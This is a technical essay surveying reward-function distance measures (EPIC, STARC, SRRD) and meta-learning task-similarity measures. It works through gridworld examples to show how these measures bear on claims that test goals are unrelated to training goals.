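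The distance is *complete* if it is small whenever regret is low. This requires a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Without completeness, a large distance would not guarantee that any such switch loses much.

These definitions cover any pair of policies, so they are stricter than EPIC's regret bound, which considers only the best policies. Switching from the best policy for R₃ to the best policy for R₀ loses 1.8 out of 2.7 under R₃. But switching from walking right to pacing the corridor forever loses the full 2.7 under R₃, even though both policies earn 0 under R₀.

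Every STARC distance is both sound and complete because it measures, up to constant factors, the angle between two rewards. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid region, and each reward defines a direction in that space. When the angle between R₁ and R₂ is small, two policies that tie under R₂ can differ only a little under R₁. As the angle grows toward a right angle, they can differ more, so the possible loss grows too.

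Any other distance that is both sound and complete must agree with STARC to within constant factors. Suppose d and d′ are two such distances, and measure regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible expected returns. The worst regret is at least L × d because d is complete, and at most U′ × d′ because d′ is sound. So d is at most (U′/L) × d′, and swapping the two distances gives a limit in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

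STARC distances agree up to constant factors, so they agree on which rewards are equivalent and shrink toward 0 together, but they may rank distant pairs differently. In the corridor, for example, if we use L1, which adds up absolute differences, R₃ is at the maximum distance of 2 from both R₀ and −R₃. The L2 distance is different for these two pairs, though both L1 and L2 give valid STARC distances. This matters when someone claims that test goals are unrelated to training goals, because that is a claim about distant pairs.

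### Why EPIC's regret bound is not enough

EPIC has a regret bound, but it is neither sound nor complete. The bound is relative to ‖R‖, the norm of the reward function, which rewards for impossible transitions can increase without limit. Soundness requires a bound relative to the difference between the highest and lowest expected return that a policy can achieve.

R₃ and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders. Adding 1,000 to both for a single impossible step, such as landing in the left end after moving right from the middle, changes no policy's return, so the two rewards are still exact opposites in the corridor. But this very large shared entry reduces the EPIC distance between them to about 0.003 under uniform coverage. The regret bound still holds because the entry also makes ‖R‖ very large, but the bound no longer rules out a total loss.

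Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If the impossible step might become possible later, two reward functions that both assign it 1,000 really are close. But if a transfer test keeps the environment fixed, the distance may mostly reflect steps no agent can take.

A different example shows why EPIC is incomplete. Suppose only one action in one state is rewarded. One reward function gives 1 if the agent then stays put and 0.1 if it moves, and the other swaps these values. In any given environment, both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, so the rankings are identical, but the EPIC distance is still above 0.

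### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in practice. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions using 223 measures. Independently drawn random rewards are nearly always close to uncorrelated, so they also created intermediate rewards by moving from one member of a pair toward the other in 16 steps. They then calculated how well the distance between two rewards correlated with the regret of their optimal policies.

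| Canonical form, with L2 for size and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | 0.856 |

VAL had a consistent but not overwhelming advantage over EPIC's canonical form, doing better in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance measures. Of the 10 best measures, 8 used VAL. Switching from L2 to L1 raised VAL's correlation to 0.873.

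The choice of size and distance measures mattered about as much. Some valid STARC distances had correlations of only about 0.71, below standard EPIC, although they have the same theoretical guarantees as the best ones. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that is not a STARC distance because it removes shaping but not redistribution. EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.05 when combined with unsuitable measures of size and distance. Researchers who report a reward distance therefore need to state exactly how they computed it.

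The small random environments allowed exact calculation. Larger ones require estimates, and a second experiment shows how inaccurate these can be. In Reacher, the true reward penalises large movements and the distance from the arm's fingertip to a target. Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances from this reward to four others, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
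|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| True reward negated | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, as Skalse and colleagues point out, but the first row is a problem for anyone using the numbers themselves. A reward that expresses the same goal came out at 0.90, almost halfway along the scale. The reward with a minor second target came out closer to the random reward than to the equivalent one.

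Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated distances to estimation noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. That would not explain why the distance for the negated reward was too low. More likely, noise weakens any correlation, positive or negative, and so pulls every estimated distance toward about 1.41, the value for zero correlation.

In a transfer study, this error would favour the researchers' claim, because noise makes a test goal identical to the training goal look partly unrelated to it. A simple check is to estimate the distance between the training reward and a shaped copy of itself, using the same method and number of samples. The estimate should be 0. If it is 0.90, an estimate of 1.26 for the test reward means very little.

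EPIC seems less prone to this problem. In PointMaze, its estimated distance between the true reward and itself was below 0.0001, though comparing identical rewards is an easy case. VAL estimates the return a fixed policy would collect from each state, usually with a neural network, and errors in that estimate affect every canonical value, whereas EPIC only averages rewards that can be looked up.

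### SRRD and the problem of sparse data

When the rewards cannot be looked up, the only evidence may be a log of an agent's actions and the reward it received at each step. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how these missing transitions affect EPIC.

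They took one simple reward in a world of eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and calculated EPIC's canonical value for the same step each time. Shaping should not change this value, and it didn't when the data included every transition. With a third of the transitions missing, the value's standard deviation was 2.8, and with about three quarters missing it was 7.4, although the unshaped reward was only 1. EPIC's averages assume a complete set of transitions, so when some are missing the shaping terms no longer cancel.

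SRRD, short for Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds four more averages to the canonical form. Together they cancel the shaping that the other terms leave behind. Two of them are taken over steps that follow one another in the data, so those steps are likely to be available. The other two often need steps that are missing, but they also cover the steps used by the first two, so they can usually be computed from at least some data. SRRD then computes the Pearson distance, as before.

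Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping each method can leave behind. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. Relative to the largest possible canonical value, the leftover shaping is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that the log contains nearly all the steps that naturally follow one another. The bounds describe worst cases, so they do not show that SRRD is more accurate on any particular log.

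The experiments support the theory. On 20×20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues took separate samples from a reward and from a shaped copy of it. The true distance between the two is 0, and SRRD's estimates approached 0 with much less data than EPIC or DARD needed. When agents could move only to neighbouring cells, which kept coverage below 10 per cent however long they ran, EPIC did hardly better than a correlation without canonicalising.

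A further experiment used the distances to match reward functions to agents. The researchers took several agents with different habits and either derived reward functions from their behaviour or wrote them by hand. A program then matched each reward function to an agent by finding the most similar reward functions already labelled. The experiment covered seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II and a set of hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For the game's own scores in StarCraft II, accuracy was 76.5 per cent with SRRD, 67.4 with EPIC and 69.5 with DARD. In the hospital records, no method was much more than 63 per cent accurate.

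Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because of the computation it requires. Calculating the expected returns for VAL takes repeated passes over the environment, and they argue that this can take about as much computation as training an agent, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The objection has some force in large environments, but VAL works with any fixed policy, even one that acts at random, so there is no need to search for a good one. SRRD can also be slow, because its computing time for each transition compared grows with the square of the number of samples used for averaging, whereas EPIC's grows roughly in proportion to that number. Without a direct test, there is no evidence that SRRD is more accurate than STARC, only that it can be computed from a log when there is no simulator for calculating VAL.

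Most transfer studies do not have this problem, because the researchers wrote the reward functions and built or downloaded the simulator. They can look up the reward for any step and sample as many transitions as they like. If the test tasks keep the training environment, they can use VAL, and in a small gridworld they can calculate the VAL distance exactly. If the test also changes the dynamics, a VAL distance measured in the training environment may no longer apply. They can recompute it in the test environment or use EPIC, whose canonical form does not depend on the dynamics. SRRD is useful when someone outside the project wants to check a claim of transfer and has only the published logs.

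## Distant, opposite and uncorrelated rewards

EPIC's maximum distance, 1, means that two reward functions are opposites, not that they are unrelated. Canonicalising −R gives the canonical form of R with every sign reversed, so the two canonical forms have a correlation of −1 and the distance between R and −R is 1.

Opposite rewards are closely related, because anyone who knows R can write down −R. Suppose researchers train an agent to reach a target and then test it with a penalty for reaching the same target. The agent already knows which moves lead there and can use that knowledge to stay away. Good performance on this test would not show that it can handle a goal unrelated to its training.

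Two rewards are unrelated in the statistical sense when their correlation ρ is 0. The distance between them, √((1 − ρ)/2), is then √½, or about 0.71.

The scale suits its original purpose, since a learned reward that reverses the intended one is the worst possible result. Another scale may be better for judging whether goals are unrelated. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) describes two classes of distance based on correlation. One class, which includes √((1 − ρ)/2), puts opposites farthest apart. The other, which includes √(1 − ρ²), puts uncorrelated pairs farthest apart, at 1, and opposites at distance 0. The simpler formula 1 − ρ is not a true distance, because its value from A to C can exceed the sum of its values from A to B and from B to C. If B is 45 degrees from A, and C is another 45 degrees in the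 same direction, the formula gives 0.29 for each step but 1 from A to C.

The distance √(1 − ρ²) does not distinguish a goal from its reverse. Reporting the correlation itself is safer, because readers can work out either distance from it.

### Where zero correlation falls on the scale

Solving the distance formula for the correlation gives ρ = 1 − 2D², so the middle of the distance scale is not the neutral point:

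| Distance | Correlation | Angle between canonical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 0.71 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.87 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 1 | −1 | 180° |

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate write that approximately orthogonal rewards have a distance of about 0.5, and that almost all reward functions are about that far apart. (Orthogonal means at right angles, which is the same as uncorrelated when the canonical values average zero.) The figure should be about 0.71 under their own definition, which scales both canonical rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, two rewards of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart, and half of that is about 0.71.

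The value 0.5 is correct for the distance between an ordinary reward and a trivial one. A trivial reward has a canonical form of zero, which is 1 away from anything of length 1. The value 0.5 would also be correct for orthogonal rewards if the distance were the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is another valid STARC distance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats the remark about 0.5, although one of its propositions implies that a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

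The theorems in both papers do not depend on the remark, but it could mislead someone grading a transfer test. A test reward at distance 0.6 from the training reward has a correlation of 0.28 with it, so the two goals are still partly aligned. Going by the remark, the test reward would seem to be past the neutral point and closer to the opposite goal.

### What chance would give

Independent random rewards provide a baseline. After canonicalisation with a STARC method, rewards can differ in only n = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. If one reward is a fixed direction in this space and the other is drawn at random, the fixed reward can serve as one of n perpendicular axes. The random reward's squared correlations with these axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. The correlation between the two rewards averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√n.

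Skalse and colleagues compared distances in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, so n is 96 and the typical deviation is about 0.10. Roughly 95 per cent of random pairs would have correlations between −0.20 and 0.20, and so distances between 0.63 and 0.77. This assumes that all directions are equally likely, but VAL stretches some more than others, which makes the spread somewhat wider.

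EPIC's baseline for random rewards is much narrower than STARC's, because EPIC keeps the rewards for impossible steps and does not remove redistribution. With 32 states and 4 actions, EPIC's canonical rewards can differ in 4,064 dimensions, and the typical deviation is about 0.016. A distance of 0.65 between random rewards would be unremarkable under STARC but almost impossible under EPIC.

These figures assume a separate random number for every transition, but designers usually reward the agent for reaching particular states. If the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, 32 states leave 31 free dimensions under EPIC, and the typical deviation rises to 0.18. To claim that a test reward is no closer to the training reward than chance, researchers should therefore compare it with random rewards of the same form.

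### Eight rooms in a ring

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Eight rooms, numbered clockwise from 1 to 8, form a ring. The agent can move left to the previous room or right to the next one, and every move succeeds. It gets a reward of 1 each time it enters one particular room, the goal. The discount is 0.9. The run never ends, so the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by leaving the goal and going back in.

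EPIC, with all states and actions equally likely, is simple to calculate. Whichever room the agent leaves, one draw of the next state in eight is the goal, so the average reward is 1/8. The canonical value of a step is therefore

R + 0.9/8 − 1/8 − 0.9/8 = R − 1/8,

or 7/8 for entering the goal and −1/8 for any other step. For two different goals, one step in eight enters the first goal, one in eight enters the second, and the other six enter neither. The average product of the canonical values is

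(1/8)(7/8)(−1/8) + (1/8)(−1/8)(7/8) + (6/8)(1/64) = −1/64.

The average square of each is 7/64, so ρ = −1/7 and the distance is √(4/7), or 0.756. The calculation does not use the rooms' positions, so the distance is the same for adjacent goals as for goals on opposite sides of the ring. Restricting the coverage to the 16 possible steps does not change the result, because two of them lead into each room.

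STARC takes account of what the agent can do next. With VAL, the fixed policy tosses a coin at every room. Let W₀ be the value of stepping into the goal, W₁ the value of stepping into a room next to it, and so on up to W₄ for the room opposite. Each value includes the reward for the step itself and the discounted return from the coin-tossing that follows:

- W₀ = 1 + 0.9W₁
- W₁ = 0.45(W₀ + W₂)
- W₂ = 0.45(W₁ + W₃)
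- W₃ = 0.45(W₂ + W₄)
- W₄ = 0.9W₃

The solution is 2.406, 1.562, 1.066, 0.806 and 0.725. The canonical value of a move is the value of stepping into the next room minus the average for the two possible moves. This equals half the difference between the two moves' values. A move toward the goal is worth (2.406 − 1.066)/2 = 0.670 from one room away, 0.378 from two rooms away and 0.170 from three. At the goal and in the room opposite, both moves are equally good, so their canonical values are 0.

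The table gives the value of moving right for three of the eight goals. Moving left has the same value with its sign reversed.

| Agent is in | Goal: room 1 | Goal: room 2 | Goal: room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0 | 0.670 | 0 |
| Room 2 | −0.670 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Room 3 | −0.378 | −0.670 | 0.378 |
| Room 4 | −0.170 | −0.378 | 0.670 |
| Room 5 | 0 | −0.170 | 0 |
| Room 6 | 0.170 | 0 | −0.670 |
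| Room 7 | 0.378 | 0.170 | −0.378 |
| Room 8 | 0.670 | 0.378 | −0.170 |

The squares in each column add up to 1.242. Multiplying the columns for rooms 1 and 2 entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.636, so the correlation is 0.636/1.242 = 0.512 and the distance is 0.494. For rooms 1 and 5, the products add up to −0.742, which gives a correlation of −0.597 and a distance of 0.894. The same calculation gives the other pairs:

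| Rooms between goals, counted in steps | EPIC distance | STARC correlation | STARC distance (halved) | √(1 − ρ²), from STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.859 |
| 2 | 0.756 | −0.201 | 0.775 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.756 | −0.512 | 0.869 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.756 | −0.597 | 0.894 | 0.802 |

Someone who treated a distance of 0.5 as neutral would call adjacent goals uncorrelated, although their correlation is above 0.5. Goals on opposite sides of the ring have the largest STARC distance, but goals two steps apart look least related in the last column because their correlation is closest to zero.

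Even when two goals are on opposite sides, their rewards are not opposites. The opposite of reaching room 1 is avoiding room 1, and an agent that takes the shortest route to room 5 and stays near it avoids room 1 perfectly. The STARC distance between reaching room 5 and avoiding room 1 is only 0.449.

EPIC and STARC give the same average correlation. The eight rewards add up to 1 at every step, which is a trivial reward, so their canonical forms add up to zero. Each goal's correlations with the other seven must then add up to −1, for an average of −1/7. EPIC divides this equally among the seven, while STARC makes neighbours positively correlated and distant rooms negatively correlated. Goals like these will on average be a little more than 0.71 apart simply because the agent cannot enter two rooms at once.

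Chance could also produce most of these distances. The ring has only 8 × (2 − 1) = 8 free dimensions, so the correlation between two random rewards typically deviates from zero by 0.35, and about 8 per cent of random pairs would be closer together than adjacent goals. In an environment this small, a single distance is weak evidence of whether two goals have anything in common.

The STARC distances also depend on the discount. As it falls toward 0, the distance rises to 0.71 for adjacent goals and 0.87 for goals two steps apart, because only the next reward matters and the two goals conflict in the room between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a tiny change in the discount can change the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1. Suppose that entering room 1 gives 0.9 and leaving it gives −1. With a discount of 0.9, each visit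 nets exactly zero, so this reward and its negative are both trivial and the distance between them is 0. With a discount of 0.91, each visit nets −0.01 under the reward and 0.01 under its negative, so the two are exact opposites and the distance is 1. Researchers should therefore calculate the distance with the discount they used for the agent.

### Regret between neighbouring goals

A single policy can be optimal for both goals, room 1 and room 2. Under this policy, the agent moves left from rooms 3, 4 and 5, moves right from rooms 6, 7 and 8, and then steps back and forth between rooms 1 and 2. From every room, this is a shortest route to both goals, and afterwards the agent enters each of them on every second step. An agent that learned this policy for room 1 would therefore lose no reward if the goal moved to room 2.

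Another optimal policy for room 1 does much worse for room 2. An agent that starts in room 1 and steps back and forth between rooms 1 and 8 still earns 4.74 for room 1. But it never enters room 2, so it earns nothing for that goal, where the best possible return is 5.26. The regret between optimal policies can therefore be zero or total, depending on which of two equally good moves the agent chooses. For goals two or more steps apart, an agent that starts in its own goal room and follows an optimal policy for that goal never reaches the other, so the regret is always total.

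The regret in STARC's guarantees covers all policies, so even adjacent goals can conflict completely. An agent that switches from stepping between rooms 1 and 8 to stepping between rooms 7 and 8 loses its whole return for room 1, but its return for room 2 stays at zero. The worst-case loss is thus 100 per cent of the possible range for every pair of different goals, while the STARC distances run from 0.494 to 0.894. This is consistent with the guarantees, which tie distance to regret only up to constant factors, but it means that the distance is not a percentage of return lost.

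The measures give different results because they compare different things. EPIC compares which steps the two goals reward, so it gives the same distance for any two rooms. STARC compares which moves help the agent reach each goal, so it gives a smaller distance for neighbouring rooms, where the same move usually brings the agent nearer to both. Regret between optimal policies measures how much an agent that acts optimally for one goal would lose on the other. Regret is more relevant if a researcher expects the agent to reuse its route, and STARC is more relevant if they expect it to reuse what it knows about the value of moves.

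### Eight rewards of one kind

The eight rewards are the same kind of goal, since renumbering the rooms turns the task of reaching room 1 into the task of reaching room 5 and changes nothing else. These distances cannot reflect that similarity, because they compare two rewards transition by transition and keep the room numbers fixed.

The problem is clearer with a ninth reward, which gives the agent 1 for every move to the right, whichever room it is in. The canonical value of moving right is 0.5 in every room. For any goal room, the canonical values of moving right add up to zero around the ring, so the correlation with the new reward is 0. EPIC also gives a correlation of 0, because half of the steps into any room are moves to the right. Both methods put the new reward at a distance of 0.707 from each of the eight goal rewards.

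By EPIC distance, then, the reward for walking clockwise forever is closer to the reward for reaching room 1 than any other room's reward is. The same is true of STARC distance, except for the two rooms next to room 1. If we use √(1 − ρ²) instead, the clockwise reward is the farthest away, at 1, but with EPIC's correlation the rewards for two different rooms are 0.990 apart. In a ring of 100 rooms they would be 0.99995 apart, which is too close to 1 to distinguish one kind of goal from another.

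Researchers could train an agent on seven of the rooms, test it on the eighth and correctly report a distance of 0.756 between the test reward and every training reward, which is more than the distance between uncorrelated rewards. The test goal would still be a new goal from the same family as the training goals.

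## Measures of task similarity used in meta-learning

Meta-learning researchers measure how similar two tasks are to choose training tasks, to shape what a network learns about a task, or to prove how quickly an agent can adapt. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the measures into two groups. Model-based measures compare the tasks' rewards, transitions or states. Performance-based measures compare the policies that agents learn, or measure the *transfer gain*, which is how much practice on one task speeds up learning on another.

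Transfer gain cannot show whether the tasks in a transfer test are unrelated, because it counts two tasks as similar whenever knowledge carries over between them. Every successful test would therefore involve related tasks. The other measures avoid this circularity, and researchers can check them on pairs of rewards whose relation is clear.

The corridor reward R₃ gives 3 at the right end and 1 at the left. A distance between goals should be 0 from R₃ to its rescaled copy 2R₃ and to the shaped copy with a potential of 2 in the cell before the right end, but large from R₃ to its negation, −R₃. The other corridor reward, R₀, gives nothing at the right end, so the agent goes left. Its distance from R₃ is a useful reference, because neither copy should be farther from R₃ than R₀ is.

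### Comparing rewards and dynamics directly

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, wanted agents to cope with tasks outside their training family. Their method trains a network to summarise each task as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It then mixes the embeddings of several training tasks to invent new ones, and trains the agent on made-up experience from them. A mixture is only a sensible task if distances between embeddings reflect distances between tasks, which Kim and colleagues define as

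d(i, j) = E[ |R_i(s, a) − R_j(s, a)| + η W₂(P_i, P_j) ].

E is the average over the states and actions in the agent's stored experience. P_i and P_j are the distributions of the next state under the two tasks, and the Wasserstein distance W₂ measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. If both tasks are deterministic, W₂ is the distance between the two next states. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the dynamics.

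The formula adapts the *bisimulation metric*, which compares two states within a task. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) gives the usual version, which adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the next states, measured by the same metric. The usual version therefore accounts for later rewards, whereas Kim and colleagues' version compares one step at a time.

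When two tasks differ only in reward, W₂ is zero and d is the average gap between the two rewards. R₃ and 2R₃ differ by 3 at the right end and by 1 at the left, so their average gap over the six possible steps is 0.67. R₃ and R₀ differ only at the right end, by 3, so their average gap is 0.50. R₃ is therefore farther from 2R₃, which expresses the same goal in different units, than from R₀, which sends the agent in the other direction. In general, the distance from R to cR is |c − 1| times the average absolute value of R, so 3R and −R are equally far from R.

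Kim and colleagues prove that d is a metric in the mathematical sense, which requires that only identical tasks have distance 0. By design, d therefore treats R and 2R as different tasks. The proof also assumes that the stored experience covers every state and action, because d, like EPIC, cannot detect differences outside its coverage.

Sparse rewards cause another problem. In the ring of eight rooms, the rewards for any two goals disagree on 4 of the 16 possible steps, so d is 0.25 whether the goals are neighbours or on opposite sides. A reward of zero everywhere is only 0.125 from each goal's reward, so the reward for reaching room 1 is closer to no reward at all than to the reward for reaching room 2.

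Replacing the average gap with the largest gap, δ, gives the measure a one-sided guarantee. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, prove that when two tasks share their dynamics, an agent that follows the best policy for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of return in the other. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 20δ. Tasks with nearly equal raw rewards are therefore nearly interchangeable. A large gap does not show that a policy will transfer badly, since for R₃ and 2R₃ the bound is 60 and the true loss is 0.

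Raw differences are also the right measure when the actual reward values matter. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the similarity of two rewards by their plain difference at each state and action, and that of two dynamics by the ratio of their transition probabilities. The method reuses data from old tasks in a new one, and correcting the rewards in an old log requires knowing whether they are off by 1 or by 100. An RL² agent receives rewards as input, so the distance d is also a fair measure of how unfamiliar those inputs will be in a test.

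### Comparing the best policies

An older method compares what agents do. Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti (2020), in *Information-theoretic Task Selection for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, asked which tasks from a limited supply are worth training on. Their program first trains an agent on each candidate task until it has a (nearly) optimal policy π. The difference between tasks 1 and 2 is then the average, over states s drawn from a few validation tasks, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

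Σ π₁(a|s) log( π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is 0 where the two policies choose alike, and infinite where the first sometimes takes an action that the second never takes.

The program also tests whether a candidate task is relevant to a validation task. It takes the policy learned on the candidate, trains it briefly on the validation task, and compares the policy's entropy (how random its actions are) before and after. If the entropy does not rise, the candidate counts as relevant. The program goes through the candidates one by one, keeping those that are relevant to at least one validation task and differ from every task already kept by at least a threshold ε.

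Luna Gutierrez and Leonetti tried this in six domains, including pole balancing, mazes, two running robots and the scheduling of electrical devices in buildings. Each domain had 24 to 60 candidate tasks and 5 validation tasks. In every domain, agents trained on the selected tasks did better on test tasks than agents trained on all the candidates or on random subsets. They tried each criterion alone in two domains, and neither worked as well as the two together.

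The divergence is useful as a distance between goals because scaling and shaping leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. If every state has a single best action, R, 2R and the shaped copy get the same policy and a distance of 0. When actions tie, however, even two policies trained on the same reward can have a nonzero distance. In the ring with room 1 as the goal, moving left and moving right are equally good in rooms 1 and 5. If trained policies take their preferred move with probability 0.99, the divergence is 4.50 in any room where two policies prefer different moves. Two training runs on the same reward that break both ties differently disagree in 2 of the 8 rooms, so their average divergence is 1.13.

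| Reward compared with reaching room 1 | Smallest divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward, rescaled, shaped or unchanged | 0 | 1.13 |
| Reaching room 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Avoiding room 1 | 1.13 | 4.50 |

The range in each row comes entirely from how the training runs happen to break ties. The measured distance from a task to itself can be as large as the distance to its negation, and the distance to a task with a different goal can be 0.

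Researchers could remove the ties by giving the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, so that it chooses evenly between equally good moves. But doubling the task reward then makes the bonus smaller relative to the reward, so the agent favours better moves more strongly, and R and 2R get different policies.

Raising the left end's reward from 1 to 2 removes the reason to explore the corridor. Like any comparison of optimal policies, the divergence also fails to detect this change.

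The relevance test has a different weakness. It measures how certain the policy is and ignores how well it performs, so a policy that becomes more certain of a bad action would pass. The method still suits its purpose, because someone choosing training tasks mainly wants to avoid near-duplicates, and a second task with the same best policy adds little even if its goal differs.

### How tightly the best solutions cluster

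Theorists of meta-learning often ask how far an agent has to travel from a shared starting point to the best solution of each task. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, study a learner that faces a series of tasks, makes m decisions in each, and suffers a loss on every decision. Regret has a slightly different meaning here. It is the learner's total loss in a task minus the loss of the best fixed parameters θ* for that task. If the learner starts from parameters φ and follows the gradient with step size η, its regret is at most

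‖θ* − φ‖²/(2η) + ηG²m,

where G limits how steep the losses can be. A start close to θ* makes the first term small, which allows smaller steps and so shrinks the second term too.

The *task-similarity radius* describes how tightly the solutions θ* of all the tasks cluster, which Khodak and colleagues measure by the diameter D* of the smallest region that contains them. With step sizes suited to that region, regret grows as GD*√m. A learner that treats each task separately can only guarantee GD√m, where D is the diameter of the whole parameter space. If the solutions occupy a region a tenth as wide as the space, the guaranteed regret falls by a factor of about ten. Khodak and colleagues also prove that, without stronger assumptions, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm does not require the value of D* in advance.

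A single unusual task can make the diameter D* large. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019), the same three researchers replaced D* with V, the root-mean-square distance of the solutions from their average. If 99 tasks share one solution and the hundredth lies at distance 1, D* is 1 and V is about 0.1. They call closeness to a single point a "very restricted, if natural" notion of similarity, and extend the theory to starting points that change over time and to tasks that differ only in some of their parameters.

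All these distances are between parameters, so they depend on what the parameters represent. Suppose a corridor agent's parameters are a table of the best return available after each of the six possible moves. Doubling the reward doubles every entry. The tables for R₃ and 2R₃ are 5.82 apart, and those for R₃ and R₀ are 4.45 apart, so the rescaled reward is again farther from R₃ than a reward with a different goal. If the parameters are instead the probabilities of moving right in each of the three cells, the distance between R₃ and 2R₃ is 0 because their best probabilities are the same, and R₀ is at the maximum distance from R₃, 1.73.

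Khodak and colleagues break ties by choosing the solution closest to zero, which gives a definite answer that still depends on how the policy is parameterized. Under −R₃, the agent should avoid both ends, and either move is optimal in the middle. If the table holds probabilities of moving right, the rule sets the middle entry to 0, so the agent moves left there and the distance from R₃ is 1.41. If the table holds probabilities of moving left, the same rule makes the agent move right in the middle, and the distance is 1.

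Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to agents that must earn reward while keeping costs, such as damage, under a limit. They compare policies instead of parameters:

D*² = the smallest possible average, over tasks t, of E[ KL(π_t* ‖ φ) ].

Here φ is a single starting policy, chosen to make the average as small as possible, and E averages over the states that the best policy for task t visits. The measure no longer depends on how a network encodes its policy. It also stays finite where a direct comparison of two policies would not. For example, if two policies always choose opposite moves in the same states, a starting policy that chooses each move half the time has a divergence of 0.69 from each.

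When several policies are optimal, Khattar and colleagues assume the combination that makes D*² largest. This worst-case assumption is prudent for a guarantee, but it means D*² can be above zero for identical tasks. For example, in two identical ring tasks, the agent starts in room 1 and has to keep re-entering it. In the worst case, one policy steps back and forth through room 2 and the other through room 8, which makes D*² 0.36.

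In return, the measure has a proven link to performance. If the best policies become known after each task, the average shortfall in reward after M training steps per task, over T tasks, is of the order of

(1/√M) × √( (log T)/T + D*² ),

and the same limit applies to the average violation of the cost constraints. More tasks help until the first term under the root is negligible, and after that only the similarity of the tasks matters. Khattar and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker limit for the realistic case in which the agent only finds approximate solutions. In two simulated tasks, crossing a frozen lake with holes and swinging up a jointed arm, their method reached high rewards sooner than the alternatives when the tasks were not much alike. Simply averaging earlier policies did poorly even when the tasks were similar.

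The guarantees in the two earlier papers assume convex losses, which neural network policies do not have. When its assumptions hold, though, the radius indicates how much a shared starting point can speed up learning, which none of the reward distances do.

### Running one task's model on another

Comparing best policies means solving every task first. Alam and colleagues wanted a measure that avoids this, so that engineers could pick a promising source of knowledge before training on the target task. Their method has three steps:

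1. Act at random in both tasks and record the states, actions, rewards and next states.
2. Train one network to predict the source task's rewards and another to predict its next states.
3. Use both networks to predict the data from the target task. The average errors are the distances in reward and in dynamics.

(In the published pseudocode, the target task's own models make the predictions, which would measure only how well they fit. The text makes clear that the source models should do it.)

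One experiment by Alam and colleagues comes close to the three-way test. The source task rewards a simulated cheetah for running forward, with a weight of 1, and the four target tasks use weights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. They report that the two negated rewards were the most dissimilar, as one would hope. But a perfect model of the source reward would be wrong in proportion to the change in weight, by 3, 2, 0 and 1 units respectively. The doubled reward would be half as far from the source as the reward with a weight of −1. The order is right only because of the weights they chose, since a weight of 3 would be just as far from the source as −1.

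With a perfect model, the reward error equals the average reward gap that Kim and colleagues use, measured over random behaviour. It therefore gives similar results for all three copies of R₃. Real models add their own errors, so researchers should also test the source model on fresh data from the source task and use that error as the baseline.

Alam and colleagues warn that the method may fail where random behaviour cannot capture the complexity of a task. In a longer corridor of 101 cells, for example, an agent that starts in the middle and moves at random needs 2,500 steps on average to reach an end. A shorter recording will often contain no reward, in which case R₃ and R₀ will look identical.

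The method separates differences in rewards from differences in dynamics well. When Alam and colleagues gradually stiffened the cheetah's joints, the error in dynamics rose roughly linearly. In a transfer study, this separation helps show which part of a task changed, and the method does not require access to the reward function's code.

### Distances between learned embeddings

Many recent meta-RL agents infer an embedding of the current task from their experience in it. The distance between two embeddings could be used as a measure of task similarity, but what it measures depends on how the network was trained.

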